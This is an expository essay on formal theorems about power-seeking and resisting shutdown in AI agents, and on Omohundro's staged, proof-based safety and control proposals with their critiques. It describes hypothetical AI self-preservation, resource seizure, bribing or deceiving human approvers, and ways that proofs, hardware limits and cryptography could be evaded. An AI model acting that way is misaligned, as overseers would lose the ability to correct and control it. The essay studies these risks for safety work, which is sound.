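Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to replace the informal argument for resource acquisition with a proof. They imagined a universe divided into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. More resources make more actions available, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region:

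U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. People might live in such a region, so it matters whether the agent would leave it alone.

The answer depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in the region that gives back all the resources it uses and yields some new ones. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. This result is modest because a plan that leaves the region alone might be just as good. They also prove a stronger theorem, that every optimal plan takes resources from the region if the new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

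The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose it can reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. It will take the resources as long as the best and worst states of the region differ by less than 30 in its utility function. The agent will therefore leave the resources alone only if it cares about the region enough to outweigh the gain.

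They illustrated this with a toy universe made of 0s and 1s, in which the agent tries to produce as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a digit. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every digit in that region or all but one. If it cares about the region, it burns the digits there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, inhabitants who liked their original pattern would lose it.

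Some critics of Omohundro had argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation benefits them, or would ignore humanity because resources are plentiful elsewhere. In the model, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more resources than force would. Even if resources are plentiful elsewhere, it takes Earth's too, unless doing so would use more resources than it gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought such a loss unlikely, since sunlight alone delivers about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land.

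They described the theorems as mathematically easy and called them a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. Much of the result follows from assuming that extra resources can never hurt and that the agent knows what every plan will achieve. The model does not show when a real system with limited computing power would find such a plan. It also barely covers self-protection, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on and nothing there can naturally destroy it.

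### What most reward functions favour

Shutdown fits more easily into the model of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state has a reward. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. They asked what optimal policies do for most reward functions.

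They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting from there, to achieve whatever its reward function favours:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state with no exit has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3.

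The main result comes from symmetry. Suppose shutdown is one permanent end state, and an agent that stays on can choose among three others. For any reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state produces a reward function that makes staying on best. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, and all four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is best in one case out of four. Turner and colleagues proved that such symmetries make optimal policies tend to keep options open, and that many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

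This supports Omohundro's claim that resisting shutdown requires no built-in survival instinct. But counting reward functions does not predict which one developers will choose. If they reward only the shutdown state, the optimal policy is to shut down, and by the formula that state then has the most power. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left for later work the task of extending them to the policies that real systems learn. They made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

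### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accuses Bostrom of conflating the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the effort is large and the chance of success is small. Similarly, an AI that only has to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources or improve its mind.

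In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a more basic question about Bostrom's argument: what it means for an action to promote a goal.

Gallow tests the argument with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than another to appeal to Sia, and knowing how much Sia likes one outcome does not help predict how much Sia likes the others. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one of them would protect Sia.

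With three or more options, some biases appear. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so it is rarely the best or worst option, while an action with one certain result more often is. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three actions, their chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also does not clearly favour survival, since a new and disruptive AI could make the future harder to predict if it continued to exist.

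Gallow also found biases towards keeping one's desires and towards actions that leave more choices for later. The first supports Omohundro's claim about goal protection, and the second resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. In the example with four end states, staying on leaves more choices, so both approaches favour it. But Turner and colleagues give rewards to states regardless of how the agent reached them, while Sia may also care about the route. For example, Sia might dislike pausing a calculation of pi to seize a power station, even if the extra power would help later. Gallow therefore denies that a bias towards having choices is the same as a bias towards survival, resources or power, and concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

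Both sides assume that an AI's goals are chosen at random, and this is the weak point in their arguments. The assumption is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but developers train AI for particular tasks. Gallow accepts it only for the sake of argument, and notes that an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Knowing more about the goal could strengthen or weaken the case for the drives. For example, a system that has to run a company for ten years has far more use for money and continued operation than one that fetches milk.

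### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney looked for a more general result than the earlier theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had assumed separate regions with particular rules for resources, and Turner and colleagues had assumed rewards that add up over time. Tarsney instead used decision trees, which branch at each choice or chance event and end in a final outcome, and gave the agent a random utility function over those outcomes. Tarsney still assumes, as a matter of rationality, that the agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical that exploitation would force an agent to do so.

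He concluded that power is in some sense a convergent instrumental goal, but that this often doesn't let us predict what an agent will do. Without knowing an agent's goals, we may be unable to tell which of two options offers more power. A factory and a law firm, for example, are useful for different things. Predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Shulman and Bostrom had reached a similar view by less formal means. An AI that could overpower everyone has the clearest reason to act on the drives, while whether weaker systems have such a reason depends much more on their goals and circumstances.

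*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a separate objection to goal protection. It argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, only to take suitable steps toward the goals it has. A chess robot that has stopped caring about chess is not neglecting a goal of its own when it doesn't play. The objection works against the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals. It has less force against a robot that judges a change of goal by its current utility function, as Omohundro assumed, because that robot chooses before the change.

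## Omohundro's safety proposals, from staged development to mathematical proof

Omohundro claimed that designers would have to counteract the drives, not that the drives were unavoidable. By July 2011 he had a plan for doing so, which he later called the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. It addresses a circular problem, which is that making powerful AI safe would probably require help from powerful AI that was not yet safe. He proposed starting with systems too limited to do much harm and using each one to help build a less limited successor. The idea comes from stone arches, which hold themselves up once finished but fall when half-built, so ancient builders supported them with a wooden form and removed it at the end.

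### The first systems and their limits

In a January 2012 article on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro explained why a list of forbidden acts would not be enough. The chess robot might find that it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. If its designers give it a revulsion to standing within 10 feet of one, it can rob people from just outside that distance. If they make it regard taking things by force as wrong, it can hire someone else to do it. He thought it safer to restrict what the first systems are able to use and change.

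| Limit on the first systems | Drive it counteracts |
|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Self-protection by spreading copies; taking over other computers |
| Use only a fixed pool of resources | Resource acquisition |
| Shut down reliably in specified conditions | Self-protection |
| Improve themselves only in ways that keep the limits in place | Self-improvement |

In 2012 Omohundro wanted to write these limits into the system's values. The system would place a low value on resources outside its pool and a high value on shutting down gracefully, and it would need human approval before changing itself. A year later he proposed proving the limits as theorems. Engineers would first write a formal model of the hardware and programming environment, stating exactly what each instruction does. They would then prove within that model that no run of the program can break a limit.

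A fixed energy budget shows how such a proof works. Let B be the budget and E(t) the energy used after t steps. Engineers prove that E(0) = 0 and that whenever E(t) ≤ B, every instruction the program can execute next leaves E(t+1) ≤ B. The program therefore never exceeds its budget, however long it runs. A simple way to satisfy the second condition is to halt the program before any instruction that would push energy use above B. The proof doesn't involve the program's goal, so it holds whether the program plays chess or makes paperclips.

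The first systems would then help design safer hardware, model human values and forms of government, simulate the effects of relaxing a limit, and write safety proofs for their successors. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a proof checker is short enough for them to write and inspect themselves.

The later stages are much vaguer than the first. In a July 2015 post on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro acknowledged that safety is harder to specify for systems that engage directly with the world, and said he would present approaches to this later.

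The strategy also has to account for people who don't follow it. Omohundro noted in 2013 that a system without safety limits can use its resources more efficiently, so safe systems need more resources to keep up. He compared harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to stop early and extremely hard to stop late. He thought that detecting harmful systems early might require pervasive surveillance, but hoped that AI could limit the surveillance to precisely specified dangers and provably keep everything else private.

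### Where a proof can fail

Omohundro himself raised several difficulties in the 2013 posts. The most basic is that a proof about a system is reliable only if its model of the system is accurate. For example, researchers had recently extracted a secret key from one virtual machine by running another on the same computer. The two were supposed to be separate, but they shared an instruction cache, a small store of recently used instructions, whose behaviour leaked information about the key.

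A proof about source code can also miss what happens when a compiler turns that code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door to the operating system and passes the code for doing so to any new copy of the compiler. The back door can remain even when the source code of both programs is proven correct. Omohundro concluded that engineers need proofs at every level, starting from a checker that people can verify by hand.

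A proof also can't prevent physical failures, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, so engineers can only put a bound on the probability of failure. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit fails once in a million calculations, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a trillion. But an attacker who can overheat both units at once removes that independence, so the one-in-a-trillion estimate no longer holds.

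A system that wants to escape its limits has a reason to look for situations where the model behind the proof is wrong. Omohundro therefore thought that a system should also "want" to obey its limits. This motive alone is not enough either, because the system might fail to find an action that obeys the limits, or might understand them differently from its designers. His 2013 plan called for both the proof and the motive, so it still depended partly on giving AI the right goals.

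### The reply to Gödel and Turing

Critics often objected that Gödel and Turing had shown such proofs to be impossible. Omohundro answered in 2015 that engineers have no use for the odd cases these theorems rely on, and he was right about the halting problem. Turing showed that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. People can still prove that a particular program stops, and a safety rule can reject every program without a proof. Such a rule would exclude some harmless programs, but it would also exclude every program that breaks the stated requirement.

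Alfonseca and colleagues raised the objection again, arguing that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, pointed out that popular summaries had exaggerated this into a refutation of safe design in general. If that were true, it would also undermine the well-established field of formal verification.

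Omohundro had a more practical reason for insisting on proof. In another July 2015 post, he wrote that an AI taught morality by reinforcement learning (reward and correction) might well be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of its safety to release it responsibly.

### Can a superintelligence guess a 500-bit key?

Omohundro also looked for limits that no amount of intelligence could overcome. In a September 2014 post on Self-Aware Systems, he used the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the visible universe can have performed at most 10¹²² operations since the Big Bang. That is roughly 2⁴⁰⁵, although the post gives 2⁴⁰⁶. A 500-bit key has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible values, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so trying them all at one operation each would take about 3 × 10²⁸ times as many operations as the universe can have performed. Omohundro concluded that people can already build locks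 that will hold against a future superintelligence.

The post goes too far in saying that this holds even if the whole universe works as a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could find a 500-bit key in about 2²⁵⁰ steps (roughly 2 × 10⁷⁵), the square root of the number of possible keys. That is far below 10¹²², though still far beyond any machine that people could build. Doubling the key to 1,000 bits restores the margin.

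A more serious gap is that Lloyd's limit covers only brute-force search. Codebreakers usually look for mathematical structure that makes most of the search unnecessary. For example, the security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Trying every possible factor of a 512-bit number is hopeless, yet in 1999 researchers factored one, RSA-155, by a much more efficient method. Standard RSA keys now have 2,048 bits or more.

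In 2024, Omohundro wrote that mainstream cryptography has "unknown vulnerability to powerful AI attack". He preferred methods that stay secure however much computing power the attacker has, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. The vulnerability matters for his later proposals because they depend on digital signatures and secret keys.

### Proof-carrying code and provable contracts

In May 2023, almost seven years after his last post on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro returned to the subject in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He called current methods of aligning AI with human wishes important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. That September, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out a full alternative in *Provably safe systems*.

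Their basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. A provable contract extends this to physical actions. For example, secure hardware inside a drone would check that a flight obeys the rules before allowing the drone to take off. Provable meta-contracts would govern how people write and change the other contracts, much as a constitution governs laws.

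Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and release a virus. The design AI would not produce the virus without a proof of safety. The group could not switch to another AI, because the chips would run only certified programs, and the machines that assemble DNA would require a separate proof. The drones would not fly the virus to its target. An attacker would have to defeat every barrier, although a shared hardware flaw could defeat several at once.

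Several of their examples build the old scaffolding limits into hardware. A chip that works only in certain places keeps an AI on specified machines. Another chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens, which limits the AI's resources and lets whoever issues the tokens shut it down by stopping the supply. The motive that Omohundro asked for in 2013 matters much less here, because the hardware checks each proof the same way whether or not the AI that wrote it is well-meaning.

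Tegmark and Omohundro also make a controversial proposal about neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, which they consider too messy to verify. The networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would convert these into ordinary code with proofs, while people kept control of the specification. They concede that a network may have to reach human-level intelligence before it can write out what it has learned as code, which some researchers would consider too late. They put more hope in separate tools that examine a trained network from outside.

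The subtitle describes this as "the only path to controllable AGI", and the argument for that claim rests on another of Gödel's theorems, the completeness theorem. Under that theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must break the safety rule. A powerful AI may find that sequence.

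This argument is weaker than it looks, because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. Checking a device with 500 bits of memory state by state could mean visiting 2⁵⁰⁰ states, which Omohundro's own post says is infeasible. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that there is a flaw, and if there is one, an attacker may have just as much trouble finding it. The theorem gives a good reason to design systems that have short proofs, but it doesn't rule out other approaches.

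### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Omohundro also co-wrote, with 16 others, the broader *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which divides the task into three parts. A world model describes what the AI's actions will do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

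Each part comes in different strengths. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can inspect, or equations that engineers derived from the laws of physics. A verifier might run a standard set of tests, put a firm upper bound on the chance of failure, or produce a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the strongest verifiers as giving real guarantees, but those guarantees can be probabilistic, so the framework is less absolute than the 2023 paper.

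Their examples vary greatly in difficulty. For an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which nobody yet knows how to write as a formula.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that provably stays safe for n steps in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least

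(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The formula makes the uncertainty explicit, but someone still has to justify the value of ε. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover would also need accurate predictions. The second point offers limited reassurance, because a defender's model has to cover every plan an attacker might choose, and the attacker only has to predict the results of one.

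The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objected that this framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather work directly on what could go wrong. The two approaches overlap more than his objection suggests, because a verifier also needs a list of possible attacks.

### Contracts instead of lawsuits

In *Regulating AGI* (November 2025), Omohundro applied provable contracts to the law. Liability gives companies a reason to make safe products, because victims can sue. But victims have to know whom to sue, and Omohundro expected AGI to be able to erase records, hide where it came from and act anonymously. Anyone can already modify a freely available model on a home computer. Even a successful lawsuit also comes only after the harm has happened.

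He also rejected the common proposal to have a person approve an AI's decisions. People think too slowly for this, and an AI could bribe, blackmail or deceive them. He wanted people to write the rules in advance and machines to do the checking. An AI would submit each proposed action with a proof that it follows the rules, and the contract would carry out the action only if the proof is correct.

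The same method would let people use an AI they don't trust. They could ask it for a program and a proof that the program meets their specification, and a 708-line checker would be enough to check the proof. Rules could also address hardware faults, but only those already discovered. For example, some memory chips flip bits when a program reads nearby cells in certain patterns, so a contract could require proof that a program never uses those patterns.

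The essay is less clear about who would decide what the contracts say. Omohundro suggested that standards bodies could write shared security contracts, and acknowledged that the system would have to fit existing contract law. He has continued to present the programme, most recently in *Provable AI Safety* (2026), a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars that the organisers posted in February.

### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

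The most detailed criticism came from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson pointed out that proofs apply to symbols, and that no engineered system comes with a proof of how it will behave physically. Engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

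Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. Dickson thought this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

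Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreeing with most of its points but not its conclusion. He argued that the laws of physics that govern everyday life are well understood and that a proof does not have to simulate every event. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness *k* and the system has total energy *E*, the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. Another commenter objected that there is no reason to expect such a neat formula for a large neural network. In response, Omohundro proposed proving limits on what the network can do while leaving its thinking unpredictable.

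On DNA, he proposed a much narrower guarantee. A synthesis machine would make only sequences that a responsible authority has digitally signed, and would erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine follows these rules, while biologists would still judge which sequences are safe. This answers the demand for whole-body simulations well. But the 2023 paper had also promised design software that would produce only what is "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection still applies to that software.

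Omohundro also used the example of bridges. Engineers build them safely by following known rules, and he suggested that AI could prove that a design follows those rules. A commenter replied that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still make it happen. Omohundro accepted that current engineering rules would not protect against a powerful adversary. His proofs would have to cover every action open to a specified class of attackers, which again depends on a complete model of what they can do.

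Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether a physical machine matches the one in the proof, because the manufacturer could have changed a circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro had already listed this among their unsolved problems, citing an attack that hides a back door in a single tiny component of a chip. They hoped for tamper sensors, records of each part's history, and hardware that is easy to inspect.

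### What AI theorem proving has changed

In 2015 Omohundro could point to verified chips, compilers and operating systems, but people had written most of the proofs, which took great effort. Dickson expected AI to help with the proofs, and it has improved at this very quickly. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (November 2025) reported that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof from a human specification, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal.

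Tegmark compared the work to looking for a needle in a haystack, because finding a proof is hard but checking one takes only about 300 lines of Python. Omohundro had planned to divide the work this way, with an AI producing a proof too long for people to follow and a small program checking it so that people could trust it. The length and difficulty of proofs are now a much weaker objection to his programme than when Dickson wrote.

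Other parts of the task remain hard, because a safety proof needs a specification that captures what people want and a model that matches the machine. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, avoids both problems because the hypothesis has had an agreed meaning since 1859 and makes no claim about physical objects. AI can help draft the specification and the model, and can look for cases where two drafts disagree, but no proof checker can verify that the final version is the right one. For example, verified code for Signal would remove many ways of attacking the app but would not stop someone from reading messages over a user's shoulder.

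Getting these designs adopted is another obstacle, and more capable AI may make it worse. Omohundro told his critics in 2024 that his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he called the possibility of an AI hiding outside it "potentially huge". By then, a capable open model could run on a $90 computer. He expected governments and companies to replace their insecure systems only after large AI-powered attacks began, and thought the most useful work in the meantime was preparing detailed plans.
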